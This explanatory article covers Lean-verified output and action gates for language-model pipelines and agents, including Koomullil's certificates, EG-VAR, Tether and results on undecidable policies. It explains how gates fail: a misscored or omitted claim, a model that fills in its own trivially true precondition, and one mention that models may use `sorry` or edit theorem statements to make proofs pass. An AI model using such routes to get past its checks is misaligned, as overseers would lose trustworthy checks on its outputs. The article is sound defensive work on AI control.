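# Machine-checked proofs of AI output gates: what they guarantee and what they assume

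## Gates, oracles and proof kernels

An output gate is a small program that checks each answer or action an AI system proposes, and releases or blocks it before it reaches a person or another machine. The gate follows a fixed rule, such as "release only if no retrieved document contradicts the answer". Because gates are short and their rules are exact, programmers can go beyond testing and prove that a gate obeys its rule on every possible input. They do this with a theorem prover, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Several papers from 2026 present such proofs for gates around language models, using the theorem prover Lean.

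A program of a few lines cannot work out whether a document contradicts a sentence, so the gate relies on an oracle, an outside source whose verdict it accepts without checking. The oracle is usually another language model, but it can also be a tool's reading or a person's approval. A proof about the gate covers what the gate does with the oracle's answer, but not whether that answer is right, so a verified gate can still act on a wrong verdict.

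### One answer, step by step

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives the example of a clinical tool that discusses the blood thinner apixaban for a patient whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is 22 mL/min. One sentence of the tool's answer puts that value within the drug's permitted range, but the drug label it retrieved requires at least 25 mL/min.

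The generator, the untrusted model that proposes outputs, produces the answer by sampling one piece of text after another. A retrieval program supplies the documents. An embedding model turns the query into a vector, a list of numbers, and the program ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. The ranking is exact arithmetic, but it uses numbers that a model produced. In Koomullil's example, rewording the query lowers a similarity score from 0.84 to 0.71.

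A second model call then splits the answer into weighted atomic claims, each a single factual statement. A third model compares every claim with every retrieved passage and returns three numbers that add up to 1, which measure how far the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

The remaining steps are arithmetic. For each claim, a program takes the highest support score and the highest contradiction score from any passage and compares each with a threshold. It then adds up the weights of the supported claims and, separately, those of the contradicted claims. The gate releases the answer if the supported share is high enough and the contradicted share is below a limit. If the contradiction threshold is 0.5 and the kidney claim has a contradiction score of 0.9 against the label, a gate that allows no contradicted weight blocks the answer. Koomullil points out that a score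 based on support alone could be 95 percent for the same answer, and a gate using that score could release it.

| Step | What does it | Rule or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | Generator | Judgment |
| Find documents | Embedding model, then a ranking program | Judgment, then rule |
| Split the answer into atomic claims | Language model | Judgment |
| Score each claim against each passage | Language model | Judgment |
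| Compare scores with thresholds, add up weights | Program | Rule |
| Release or block | Gate | Rule |

A proof can cover the arithmetic on the scores, but it takes the scoring of the claims as given. The line between the two is the trust boundary. Gates on actions have the same layout. For example, when an agent proposes to delete a file, a small program checks stated preconditions before anything happens to the disk. Koomullil calls the model "the proposer rather than the last writer to the world".

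### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Every expression in it has a type. For example, `3` has the type `Nat`, the natural numbers. Propositions are types too. To prove a proposition `P`, one constructs a term of type `P`, and that term is the proof (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, 2026).

A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, a company's blog post for programmers, shows a TypeScript function that chains two other functions next to a Lean proof, with the same body, that implication chains from P through Q to R. A proof of a "for all" statement is also a function. For example, a proof that something holds for every number takes any number and returns the proof for that number, so one finite term can cover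 infinitely many cases.

Here is a gate reduced to a single comparison, with a theorem about it. `refuted` is the total weight of contradicted claims, in whole units.

```lean
def gate (refuted limit : Nat) : Bool := decide (refuted ≤ limit)

theorem released_within_limit (refuted limit : Nat)
    (h : gate refuted limit = true) : refuted ≤ limit :=
  of_decide_eq_true h
```

The `def` line is the program, which compares the two numbers and returns true (release) or false (block). The three lines below it are the theorem. For any natural numbers `refuted` and `limit`, given a proof `h` that the gate returned true on them, `refuted` is at most `limit`. This covers every pair of numbers, including those a test suite would not try. The theorem's statement ends at `:=`, and its proof follows. The proof applies `of_decide_eq_true`, a lemma from Lean's library, to `h`. The lemma turns "the test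 for this inequality came out true" into the inequality itself, so the result is a term of the required type.

Most people build longer proof terms with tactics, which are small programs that search for a term. For example, `omega` solves problems in linear arithmetic. Once Lean has turned the source text into a complete proof term, the kernel, a separate and much smaller program, checks that the term has the type of the statement. If a bug in a tactic produces a bad term, the kernel should reject it. Freer and Subramanian put the kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, while Koomullil's earlier paper, *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), gives about 5,000. At either size, a determined person could read all of it, but it can still have bugs.

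The kernel checks a proof relative to axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one makes logically equivalent statements equal, one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object, and one (choice) picks an element from any collection known to have one. Users can add others. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which uses an axiom from which anything follows. The kernel accepts proofs that contain `sorry`. Acceptance therefore means that a statement follows from the axioms its proof uses, and somebody still has to list those axioms, which is called an axiom audit.

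### Who may write the proof, and who the statement

The kernel checks the finished proof term, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a tactic or a language model found it. Freer and Subramanian still expect models to find workarounds that make Lean code compile, such as `sorry`, even with no intention to deceive. An axiom audit catches `sorry`. If the statement is fixed and the axioms are listed, bad proofs from a model mostly just waste computing time.

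The kernel checks the proof, but not whether the theorem states the right requirement. A model that may also edit the theorem above could replace its conclusion with `refuted ≤ refuted`, which is true of any gate, and the kernel would accept the result. It could instead change the definition of `gate` so that the gate always returns false. With a slightly different proof, the theorem would still hold, because a gate that releases nothing never releases anything over the limit. The definitions are therefore as much a part of the specification, the formal statement of what the gate must do, as the theorem is.

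This can happen without any model. Freer and Subramanian include a small authorization program that reads a list of "allow" and "deny" decisions, and they prove that a single deny anywhere in the list makes the outcome deny. The proof uses induction on the part of the list before the deny, so it covers lists of every length. But the program as printed returns deny for every list, even one containing only allows. When it reads an allow, it moves on to the rest of the list, and when the list is empty it returns deny. The theorem is still true and its proof is sound. Freer and Subramanian fairly call the program toy code, but it illustrates what they call specification risk, the danger that a formal statement differs from what its writer meant. One remedy they list, sanity-check lemmas, would have exposed the problem, because an attempt to prove that a list consisting of a single allow returns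 allow would have failed.

LambdaClass makes the same point with a sorting function proved to return a list of the same length as its input. That proof can be correct even if the function doesn't sort the list.

Boundary cases are a subtler source of such errors. Lean's library often assigns a default value where mathematics leaves an operation undefined. Division by zero, for example, returns 0. The gate in the medical example divides contradicted weight by total weight and compares the result with a limit. If the splitting model returned no claims, the result would be 0, which is under any limit. Koomullil's certificate, a record of the gate's inputs and decision together with proofs about them, closes this gap by requiring a proof that the total weight is above zero. A person had to think of that requirement, because the kernel would have accepted the certificate without it. For this reason,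 Freer and Subramanian advise that someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone starts work on a proof.

### Two claims behind one word

A "verified" gate can mean one that, for every possible input, releases only what its specification permits. A theorem prover can establish this property, called structural soundness. People may also use "verified" to mean, or let others believe, that what the gate releases is true, which no theorem in these papers establishes.

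In the example of the patient with a clearance of 22, suppose the scoring model misreads the label and returns a contradiction score of 0.2 when the right score is 0.9. If it also gives the claim a high support score, the program counts the claim as supported, the contradicted weight is zero, and the gate releases the answer. Every theorem about the gate still holds because the gate followed its rule, but a doctor now has a false statement about a drug. Conversely, a broken gate that ignores its inputs will still release many true answers, so true answers don't show that the gate is correct.

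Koomullil distinguishes computational from semantic verification. Computational verification shows that an output meets a stated specification given the pipeline's inputs. Semantic verification would show that the diagnosis or the legal brief is correct. That would take a formal model of the relevant part of the world, and Koomullil does not attempt it. Koomullil also lists problems that remain even when every proof checks. A claim that counts as supported may be false. The retrieved documents may be false, so that an answer drawn from propaganda passes as well grounded. The splitting model may also leave out a claim that a passage would have contradicted. In the patent paper, Koomullil compares the system to a formally verified calculator, which calculates correctly with whatever figures the user enters.

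*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also distinguishes what the Lean kernel has checked from whether those results apply to a running system, which depends on further assumptions, such as that monitoring hooks catch everything they should. The paper lists three things one must trust: the kernel, the correctness of the encoded definitions, and the declared external assumptions.

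A proof shows that the gate follows its rule on every input, and it holds until somebody changes the program or the rule. Whether the outputs that pass are true depends on how often the oracles err, and the only way to estimate that is to test them on data similar to the cases at hand. An oracle that did well on encyclopedia questions may do badly on drug labels.

### Why the check has to come after the generator

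Koomullil argues that improving the generator cannot yield a guarantee without a gate. The argument applies to any property that a program can test, such as "this certificate passes the kernel". If a generator samples its output at random and, for even one input, has any chance of producing an output that fails the test, it cannot guarantee that its output will pass.

Koomullil grants that this argument rests on definitions rather than experiments, but it still matters at scale. If a generator gets 999 in 1,000 certificates right, it will produce about ten bad ones on average in 10,000 independent attempts, and the chance that it produces none is roughly 1 in 22,000. Asking the same model to check its own work adds a second sample, which may greatly lower the failure rate without bringing it to zero.

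A deterministic check placed after the generator returns the same verdict on the same output every time and blocks any output that fails. The generator still fails as often as it did without the check, and if it never produces a good output, the user gets nothing.

One objection is that engineers can already constrain a generator to emit only well-formed text, and might extend this to valid certificates. Koomullil replies that the guarantee would then rest on the constraint mechanism, which would itself need verifying, so the system would still depend on a deterministic part. Another objection is that a model can always pick its most probable next word instead of sampling. The argument about chance then no longer applies, provided the hardware also computes identically each time. But such a model can still give the same wrong output on every run, and only a check or a proof about the model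 would reveal the error.

Determinism also makes a gate's decisions easier to audit. Koomullil calculates that two samples differ 87.5 percent of the time when the distribution has about 3 bits of entropy, a measure of spread. That value is typical for a model's next word at ordinary settings. An auditor who reruns the generator will therefore probably get a different answer, but can reproduce the gate's decision by rerunning it on the recorded inputs.

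The argument applies only within the trust boundary, to properties that a program can test. It does not cover claims such as "this drug is safe for this patient."

### Where the idea comes from

The split between an unreliable producer and a small, reliable checker is much older than language models. De Bruijn's criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, is that a proof system should keep its proof checker small and separate from the programs that find proofs. Koomullil compares it to Sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes none of the ingenuity that filling it in may require. On this view, most of Lean is untrusted, because its tactics, front end and mathematics library run to millions of lines and any of them may contain bugs. George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) applied the same split to software from a supplier the recipient need not trust. The supplier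 attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety policy, which the recipient checks before running the program.

In 2018, work on shields applied a related idea to reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. A shield is a component built from a formal safety rule that watches the learner's actions and corrects any that would break the rule. In April 2026, Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, put a Lean checker behind a language model that analyzes patents. A product infringes a patent claim only if it meets every limitation in the claim, and some limitations depend on others. The model splits the claim into limitations and scores how well the product's documents match each one. The Lean layer then computes a weighted average, counting a limitation as zero if one it depends on scores below a threshold. For example, three limitations with scores of 0.90,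 0.87 and 0.82, weights of 0.3, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 0.65 give a result of 84.2 percent. The kernel checked this calculation and the program that issues its certificates. The paper proposes four other uses, including checking that a product doesn't infringe other people's patents, but their main correctness arguments are informal sketches. The case study uses an invented patent claim that no court has ruled on. The May 2026 paper on language-model pipelines applies the patent work's trust boundary and definition of a valid certificate to retrieved evidence and agents' actions.

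## What is proved about a gate on answers

The answer gate in Koomullil's pipeline paper sorts each atomic claim by how strongly the retrieved passages support and contradict it, adds up the weights, and applies two tests. The paper's main lemma about this gate has a one-line proof, and how much the lemma guarantees depends on what that line does and does not use.

### From scores to a decision

The scoring model scores every pair of a claim and a passage for support, contradiction and neither. A claim's support score, β⁺, is its highest score for support across all passages, and its refutation score, β⁻, is its highest score for contradiction. The two can come from different passages, so both can be high at once, for example when an old guideline and a new one disagree.

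Two thresholds, θ_g for support and θ_c for refutation, give each claim one of four statuses.

| | β⁻ below θ_c | β⁻ at least θ_c |
|---|---|---|
| β⁺ at least θ_g | Supported | Contested |
| β⁺ below θ_g | Unknown | Contradicted |

The scheme follows a four-valued logic that the philosopher Nuel Belnap published in the 1970s, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither according to the information at hand. Koomullil doesn't claim that the logic is new, only its use to sort claims before they reach a gate.

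The program then computes four masses. The supported mass is the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. The contradicted, contested and unknown masses work the same way, and the four add up to 1. The gate releases the answer if and only if both of these hold:

- supported mass ≥ θ_e
- contradicted mass + contested mass ≤ θ_r

A contested claim counts against the answer as heavily as a contradicted one, even though some passage supports it. Unknown claims don't count towards the limit θ_r, but they reduce the share of weight held by supported claims. If θ_e is 0.70, claims without adequate support in any passage can make up 30 percent of a released answer.

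### A one-line proof

Koomullil calls releasing an answer "emission". By the "emission gate soundness" lemma, if a certificate marks its answer as released, its contradicted and contested masses add up to at most θ_r.

The certificate is a Lean structure, which is a record with named fields. Some fields hold data, such as the masses. Others hold proofs, and nobody can build the record without supplying them. One of the proof fields is the release rule. Here is the lemma for a certificate cut down to the fields that matter to the proof:

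```lean
structure Certificate where
  supported    : Rat
  contradicted : Rat
  contested    : Rat
  theta_e      : Rat
  theta_r      : Rat
  released     : Bool
  rule : released = true ↔
    (theta_e ≤ supported ∧ contradicted + contested ≤ theta_r)

theorem refuted_mass_within_limit (c : Certificate)
    (h : c.released = true) :
    c.contradicted + c.contested ≤ c.theta_r :=
  (c.rule.mp h).2
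```

`Rat` is the type of fractions. The field `rule` holds a proof that the answer counts as released exactly when both tests pass. The theorem's proof applies that field from left to right (`mp`) to the fact `h` that the answer was released, and keeps the second half of the result (`.2`). Koomullil's own proof does the same thing by unfolding the release rule stored in the certificate and simplifying some fractions.

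The cut-down version mentions neither a scoring model nor a passage, and its proof is complete. The full certificate has a field for each of two oracles, one asserting that the scores are correct and the other that the splitting model was faithful to the answer, so the lemma's axiom audit lists both oracles. The proof uses neither field, and the same line proves the inequality without them. The inequality therefore holds whether the oracles are right or wrong, although Koomullil describes the lemma as conditional on them.

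In the cut-down version the lemma guarantees almost nothing, because whoever fills in the record can write any number as the contradicted mass. The full certificate also requires proofs that the three scores for each claim and passage add up to 1, that β⁺ and β⁻ are the maxima, that every status follows from the thresholds, and that every mass is the correct share of the weight. According to a comment in the Lean code, without proofs of the masses a splitting model could falsely report a contradicted mass of zero for an answer that still contained contradicted claims. The required proofs connect the lemma's inequality to the recorded scores. Most of the protection comes from the kernel checking them afresh for each answer, and the lemma is only the last step.

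### The claim a reader wants

A doctor who sees the word "verified" will probably take it to mean something stronger than the lemma, for instance that the retrieved documents really contradict at most a fraction θ_r of the claims in a released answer. The lemma uses a model's score for contradiction, which may differ from what the documents really contradict.

To prove it, somebody would first have to define when a passage contradicts a claim, without reference to any score. They would then have to assume that whenever a passage contradicts a claim in this sense, the scoring model gives a degree of contradiction of at least θ_c. They would also have to assume that the atomic claims cover everything the answer asserts and have sensible weights. Any claim that a passage contradicts would then have a refutation score of at least θ_c, so its status would be contradicted or contested whatever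 its support score, and its weight would count towards the limit. False alarms by the scoring model would block good answers but would not invalidate the proof.

Koomullil says explicitly that the lemma is not about contradictions in the world. Nobody has a suitable formal definition of contradiction between ordinary English sentences, and no real scoring model can be assumed to catch every contradiction, so in practice the stronger claim can hold only at some error rate.

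### Five claims, scored twice

Koomullil gives a clinical answer split into five claims, with invented scores and with θ_g = 0.70 and θ_c = 0.50.

| Claim | Weight | β⁺ | β⁻ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Supported |
| Recommended drug | 2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Supported |
| Dose frequency | 1 | 0.81 | 0.02 | Supported |
| Allergy check (concludes safe) | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | Contradicted |
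| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Unknown |

Suppose the operator sets θ_e = 0.70 and θ_r = 0.05. The weights add up to 8. The supported mass is 6/8 = 0.75, so the answer passes the first test. The contradicted mass is 1.5/8 = 0.1875 and the contested mass is zero, so the answer fails the second test and the gate blocks it.

Suppose the scoring model misreads the allergy record and marks the fourth claim as supported, with a support score of 0.90 and a refutation score of 0.05. The supported mass becomes 7.5/8 = 0.9375, the contradicted mass becomes zero, and the gate releases an answer that wrongly calls the drug safe for this patient.

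The lemma holds for the blocked answer because it only concerns released answers, and for the released answer because zero is less than 0.05. Every other proof field also checks, since the masses follow from the recorded scores.

A smaller error is enough to make the gate release the answer. If the refutation score for the allergy claim falls from 0.71 to 0.49 and nothing else changes, the claim becomes unknown, the contradicted mass falls to zero, and the supported mass stays at 0.75. The model can cause this by missing the contradiction, without finding any support for the false claim.

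The limit θ_r also lets some known contradictions through. In this short answer even the lightest claim carries 0.0625 of the weight, so a single contradicted claim always blocks the answer. Adding twenty-two well-supported claims of weight 1 raises the total to 30. The contradicted allergy claim then makes up exactly 0.05, and the gate releases the answer even though the scoring model caught the error. Koomullil acknowledges that a positive θ_r allows this, and notes that the certificate still records the contradiction, so a later policy check can act on it. Setting θ_r to zero closes the gap, but then one minor contradicted claim can block a long answer. The weights come from the model that splits the answer, so the gate's operator only partly controls how much contradicted content a limit of 0.05 allows.

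### Claims that go missing

The gate can also fail if the splitting model leaves out a claim. Without the allergy claim, the total weight in the example is 6.5, the supported mass is 6/6.5, or about 0.92, and the contradicted mass is zero. The gate then releases the full answer, including the unchecked sentence about allergies.

Koomullil's remedy is a reconstruction check. A program called a canonicalizer rewrites text into a standard form. It runs once on the original answer and once on all the atomic claims joined together, and the certificate must include a proof that the two results are equal. If they differ, the gate rejects the split. If the split dropped an allergy claim, the two results should differ.

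Whether the check works then depends on the canonicalizer. If it only standardizes spacing and capitalization, it will reject faithful splits, because a model that breaks a paragraph into single statements has to reword them. If it also removes differences in meaning, the check can miss omissions. For example, a canonicalizer that turned every text into the empty string would pass every split, because the kernel would accept the equality each time. A good canonicalizer would have to recognize when two differently worded texts assert the same things, which is another judgment about language. Koomullil therefore keeps the faithfulness of the split as an oracle and says that the check reduces the risk of omission without removing it. Koomullil also marks the check as "specified", meaning the obligation is written out precisely but not yet compiled in Lean.

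### Answers that come out of a proof

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a system that uses no scores. It handles questions that a program can answer from a data source, though so far only from single tables. EG-VAR releases a claim as VERIFIED only if the claim has a Lean proof that traces back to a recorded tool call. The paper was accepted for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

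One of Ren's examples asks "Which crater has the largest diameter?" about a table of craters. A language model, the formalizer, first translates the question into a Lean type. Producing a term of that type requires a name, a value, and evidence that the named crater has the largest value in the diameter column. Two of the paper's three evaluations use types prepared in advance instead of the formalizer. A second model, the solver, then requests a tool call that finds the row with the largest diameter and reads its name. An ordinary program runs the query on the table and returns "cleopatra" and 78. The runtime, a Python program that coordinates the models and tools, logs the call and writes the results into a Lean file as axioms.

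These readings establish facts about table cells: 78 is the largest number in one column, and "cleopatra" is in the name column of the same row. To reach a statement about craters, the proof needs a lift, a rule prepared in advance for this table. The lift here is that whatever is named in the row with the largest value has the largest value. The solver writes a proof that combines the readings with the lift, and the kernel checks it.

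The system takes its published answer from the accepted proof. Ren observed that models with the same tools but no gate sometimes looked up the right values and then answered from memory. Taking the answer from the proof prevents this. If the solver runs out of attempts before the kernel accepts a proof, the system abstains.

EG-VAR also grades evidence, from strongest to weakest, as Verified, Supported, Plausible or Speculative. A proof can lower the grade of evidence but never raise it, so Speculative evidence cannot become Verified through a chain of reasoning.

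### Two theorems and their assumptions

Ren states two safety theorems. The first, on unsupported outputs, is that if the system returns an answer as VERIFIED and the answer's Lean file passes an axiom audit, then every tool reading the proof depends on matches a tool call in the log, and every other axiom belongs to EG-VAR's fixed library, to Lean's three standard axioms, or to the lifts for that table. The second, on deductive errors, is that every inference step in a VERIFIED output type-checks in Lean's kernel under the declared axioms.

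The theorem on deductive errors adds little to the fact that the kernel accepted the proof. In the theorem on unsupported outputs, the part about permitted axioms largely repeats its own condition, since the audit restricts the axioms to those groups. The new content is that readings match logged calls, which Lean has not checked. Ren argues for it in prose, listing each place where the Python function that assembles the Lean file writes an axiom and explaining why a logged tool result must come first. The argument is reasonable, but it covers only one version of the program, and a later edit to the Python code could invalidate it without causing a kernel error.

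The paper's description of the system is also inconsistent in places. Ren presents the rule `mkVerified` as the only way to create Verified evidence, but the lifts create it too, and the audit accepts proofs that use readings and lifts without that rule. One worked example finishes its arithmetic with `native_decide`, a Lean tactic that runs compiled code and relies on an axiom outside the permitted groups, so the audit as described should reject that proof.

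The guarantee depends mostly on the tools and the lifts being correct. If a tool computes the wrong total, or the table contains a wrong figure that the runtime's checks don't catch, the proof starts from a false axiom, and its conclusion can be false even if every later step is valid. A lift is also an axiom, so the kernel checks that it is well formed but not that it is true. For example, if the crater table had a second text column for the person each crater honors, and the lift used that column by mistake, EG-VAR could prove that a person has the largest diameter.

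One table of country populations came with 63 lifts, which Ren calls audited. According to the paper, Claude Sonnet proposed the lifts, a system based on GPT-5.4 criticized them, and Lean checked their types. Ren reviewed acceptance rates and recurring faults for whole batches but didn't edit individual entries, so language models did most of the auditing. The lifts are fixed and public, though, so a skeptical user can read the ones for a given table before relying on any answer from it.

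Neither theorem covers the translation of the question into formal language. When Ren used a model as the formalizer, the kernel accepted several proofs that answered the wrong question. Asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, the formalizer dropped "top five", and the system returned 241.6 instead of the reference answer, 276.06. Asked for the average prominence of high peaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the formalizer left out the country, although its log recorded a filter for that country. Both proofs were valid and used genuine tool readings.

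Unlike Koomullil's gate, EG-VAR needs no model to judge whether a passage contradicts a claim. A person can inspect the lifts once and reuse them for many questions, and the tool readings are exact calculations. But EG-VAR can only handle claims that somebody can write as a Lean type and for which a lift exists, which excludes clinical recommendations in free text.

### A gate that blocks everything

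One of Ren's test questions needed a lift that was not on the table's list, so EG-VAR abstained. Without the gate, the same model with the same tools gave the right answer, though the operation it used produced the right number only by coincidence. The theorems do not rule out such losses. A version of EG-VAR that always abstained would satisfy both theorems, because they cover only what it releases.

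*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. In the paper's terms, a gate is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A proof of soundness alone does not show that a product ever answers a question, because a gate that blocks everything is sound. Similarly, a gate that passes everything is permissive.

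Koomullil's lemma is a soundness result in this sense, but the certificate contains more than the lemma needs. The certificate's release rule is an "if and only if", so a valid certificate cannot block an answer whose masses pass both tests. The gate therefore releases exactly the answers that satisfy its rule on scores, but the rule itself can be useless. The supported mass cannot exceed 1, so if an operator set θ_e to 1.1, the gate would never release anything, and all the proofs would still hold.

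The same paper offers an alternative to blocking a whole answer over one bad claim. Koomullil defines the maximal certifiable residue as the subset of claims with the greatest total weight among those that satisfy every constraint the operator has set. In the five-claim example, one constraint admits only supported claims, which removes the allergy check and the follow-up schedule. Another permits the drug order only if the allergy check is supported, so the drug order is removed too. The diagnosis and the dose frequency remain, with a combined weight of 4 out of 8, and the system logs the claims it dropped.

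This recovers part of the answer, but the permitted subset with the greatest weight is not necessarily useful. Here, the released text gives a dose frequency for a drug it no longer names. Finding the residue can also take a lot of computing, which Koomullil leaves to an untrusted solver. The kernel then checks the result, including a proof that no other permitted subset weighs more. Twenty claims have over a million subsets, so comparing them one by one soon becomes impractical, and the solver has to supply a proof that avoids doing so.

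### Policies that no algorithm can decide

In a technical report dated November 2026, Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies, every sound gate must block some permitted outputs. They assume a generator that can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. An exact gate then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right verdict on whether an output is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every sound gate blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and every permissive gate passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

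The proof constructs an algorithm that sorts all strings into passed and blocked. A gate may take the prompt into account, so the algorithm first finds a prompt for the given string. It searches through all prompts and random choices until the generator produces that string. The search always ends because the generator can produce every string. The algorithm then runs the gate on the prompt and string.

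A sound gate for an undecidable policy must wrongly block infinitely many permitted strings. Soundness means that every string the gate passes is permitted, so its only errors are permitted strings it blocks. If there were finitely many of these, one could list them in a table and correct the gate's verdict on each. The corrected algorithm would decide the policy, which is impossible because the policy is undecidable.

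People might well want the policies that Amer and colleagues show to be undecidable. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever perform a harmful action. For any program, we can write a second one that runs it silently and wipes the disk if it finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when the first finishes, so a gate that always judged such programs correctly would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. For a gate on answers, the closest case is a policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic. That policy is also undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. By contrast, a policy that only bans a list of phrases is decidable.

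Koomullil's release rule is also decidable, because it only compares fractions computed from a finite table of scores. The theorem therefore doesn't weaken the emission-gate lemma. It matters for attempts to replace the rule about scores with a rule about truth, but even there it doesn't settle every case. "Contradicted by the retrieved documents" doesn't specify a definite set of outputs until someone defines it, and some definitions may be decidable.

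Amer and colleagues note that the result has limits because real systems cap the length of their outputs. With a cap there are only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact gate exists in principle, if only as an enormous table of verdicts. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can construct that gate for every length limit, but this doesn't rule out building one for a particular system.

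The theorem also does not depend on how often each string occurs. Suppose a finite set of outputs covers 99.9 percent of what users will see. A gate that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and in ordinary use it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1 percent of the time. Building it would still require knowing which outputs in the set are permitted. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a particular gate performs badly, but it does show that better engineering cannot produce a general gate that never errs in either direction on an undecidable policy.

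The report is the first version of a preprint, and Amer and colleagues say that several of its results are close to known ones. Hamlen and colleagues had already shown in 2006 that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can exactly enforce only decidable properties. The main proof is short enough for a reader to check directly.

A monitor that watches a program's actions as they happen can stop the program just before it performs a forbidden action, even though no gate can tell from the text of every program whether it will perform one. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if the forbidden actions form a definite list and the monitor can observe and stop every action.

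## What is proved about a gate on actions

An agent acts through tool calls, such as a request to delete a file or order a drug. Each call has a name and a list of arguments, so a gate can check it before it runs. In Koomullil's apixaban example, the gate blocks an order for the standard dose and refers it to a person because the patient's creatinine clearance is below 25. The check compares the patient's clearance with the number 25, which somebody had to write into the gate. It would block the order even if the scoring model had misread the drug label and the answer gate had released the false sentence.

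### Before and after one deletion

Koomullil's certificates for actions use Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct that Tony Hoare published in 1969. A precondition is what must be true of the system's state before an action may run. A postcondition describes how the state afterwards must relate to the state before. Both are Lean predicates that a program can evaluate on a model of the system. For files, the model records each path's timestamp, content and owner.

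In the example, a user asks an agent to tidy some project notes by deleting drafts older than 30 days and merging the rest. The precondition for a deletion is that the file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is inside the sandbox, the part of the disk the agent can access. The postcondition is that the file is gone and nothing else has changed.

The agent first proposes to delete `notes/old_meeting.md`, which is 52 days old, belongs to the user and is in the sandbox. The gate lets the deletion run and then checks the postcondition. Later the agent proposes to delete `notes/shared/team_design.md`. The team owns that file, so the precondition fails and the gate blocks the deletion. This example is only an illustration, and the one Koomullil compiled in Lean has a simple counter as its state.

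An action certificate records the action, its arguments, the states before and after, and proofs that both conditions hold. A trajectory certificate is a list of these with a proof that each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. Without that proof, someone could certify the deletion of the team's file in an imaginary state where the user owns it. The runtime still has to read the first state correctly from the real disk, because the proof doesn't connect the two.

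Koomullil proves that every step in a valid trajectory certificate is safe in this sense. Each step's record contains the necessary proofs, so most of the protection again comes from checking each new certificate. In the printed sketch, the conditions are also fields of the record. A model that filled in the whole record could choose a precondition that is always true, and the certificate would pass. The runtime must therefore take the conditions from the operator's policy and accept only the action and its arguments from the model.

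The postcondition is also checked too late to prevent harm. If the executor deleted the wrong file, the check would fail only after the file was gone.

### A proof over every sequence of actions

A trajectory certificate covers one run. Before deploying an agent, an operator may want to know that no sequence of permitted actions can lead to a bad state. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. By induction, the invariant then holds after any number of actions.

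*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that run shell commands. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a sensitive server inventory over the report, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the gate should allow only the first, so it has to remember what the agent has done.

Tether's policy state has three parts: a label for the agent's context (everything the model has seen), the agent's privilege level, and a map that gives each file or network address its own labels. For confidentiality, the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Tether describes everything an agent does with eleven abstract actions, each of which changes the state in a fixed way. These are the main ones:

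| Action | Change in the policy state |
|---|---|
| Read a file, or receive network data | The context's label rises to at least the source's label |
| Write to a file from the context | The file's label rises to at least the context's label |
| Copy one file to another | The target takes the source's label, combined with its directory's |
| Delete a file | The file's labels return to the lowest level |
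| Upload or send data | None |

Copying the inventory into the report labels the report Sensitive. A rule that allows only Public files to be uploaded then blocks the second upload, even if the agent first passes the inventory through ten temporary files.

To verify a policy, an operator describes a bad state. The safety statement is that for every finite list of actions, running the list under the policy from the starting state does not end in a bad state. In symbols, with Π for the policy, S₀ for the starting state and ā for the list:

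∀ ā, ¬ bad(exec_Π(S₀, ā))

One policy that Sistla and colleagues verify keeps secret data out of the agent's context. Its rules deny any read, or any receipt of network data, when the source's label is above Sensitive. The bad state is a context labeled Secret.

Suppose the context's label is at most Sensitive after some number of actions, and the agent proposes another. If the action is a read and the policy permits it, the source's label is at most Sensitive. The context's new label is the higher of its old label and the source's label, so it is also at most Sensitive. If the policy denies the read, the state does not change. No action other than reading or receiving changes the context's label. In every case the label is still at most Sensitive, which completes the induction step.

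Here is the same argument in Lean for a simplified system whose only action is reading. Labels are numbers from 0 (Public) to 3 (Secret).

```lean
def step (taint label : Nat) : Nat :=
  if label ≤ 2 then max taint label else taint

theorem step_safe (taint label : Nat) (h : taint ≤ 2) :
    step taint label ≤ 2 := by
  unfold step
  split
  next hl => exact Nat.max_le.mpr ⟨h, hl⟩
  next => exact h

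theorem run_safe (labels : List Nat) (taint : Nat) (h : taint ≤ 2) :
    labels.foldl step taint ≤ 2 := by
  induction labels generalizing taint with
  | nil => exact h
  | cons label rest ih =>
    exact ih (step taint label) (step_safe taint label h)
```

`taint` is the context's label. `step` raises it after a permitted read and leaves it unchanged after a denied one. `step_safe` is the induction step, with one line for each case. `run_safe` extends the result to lists of attempted reads of any length, using `foldl` to apply `step` to each read in turn.

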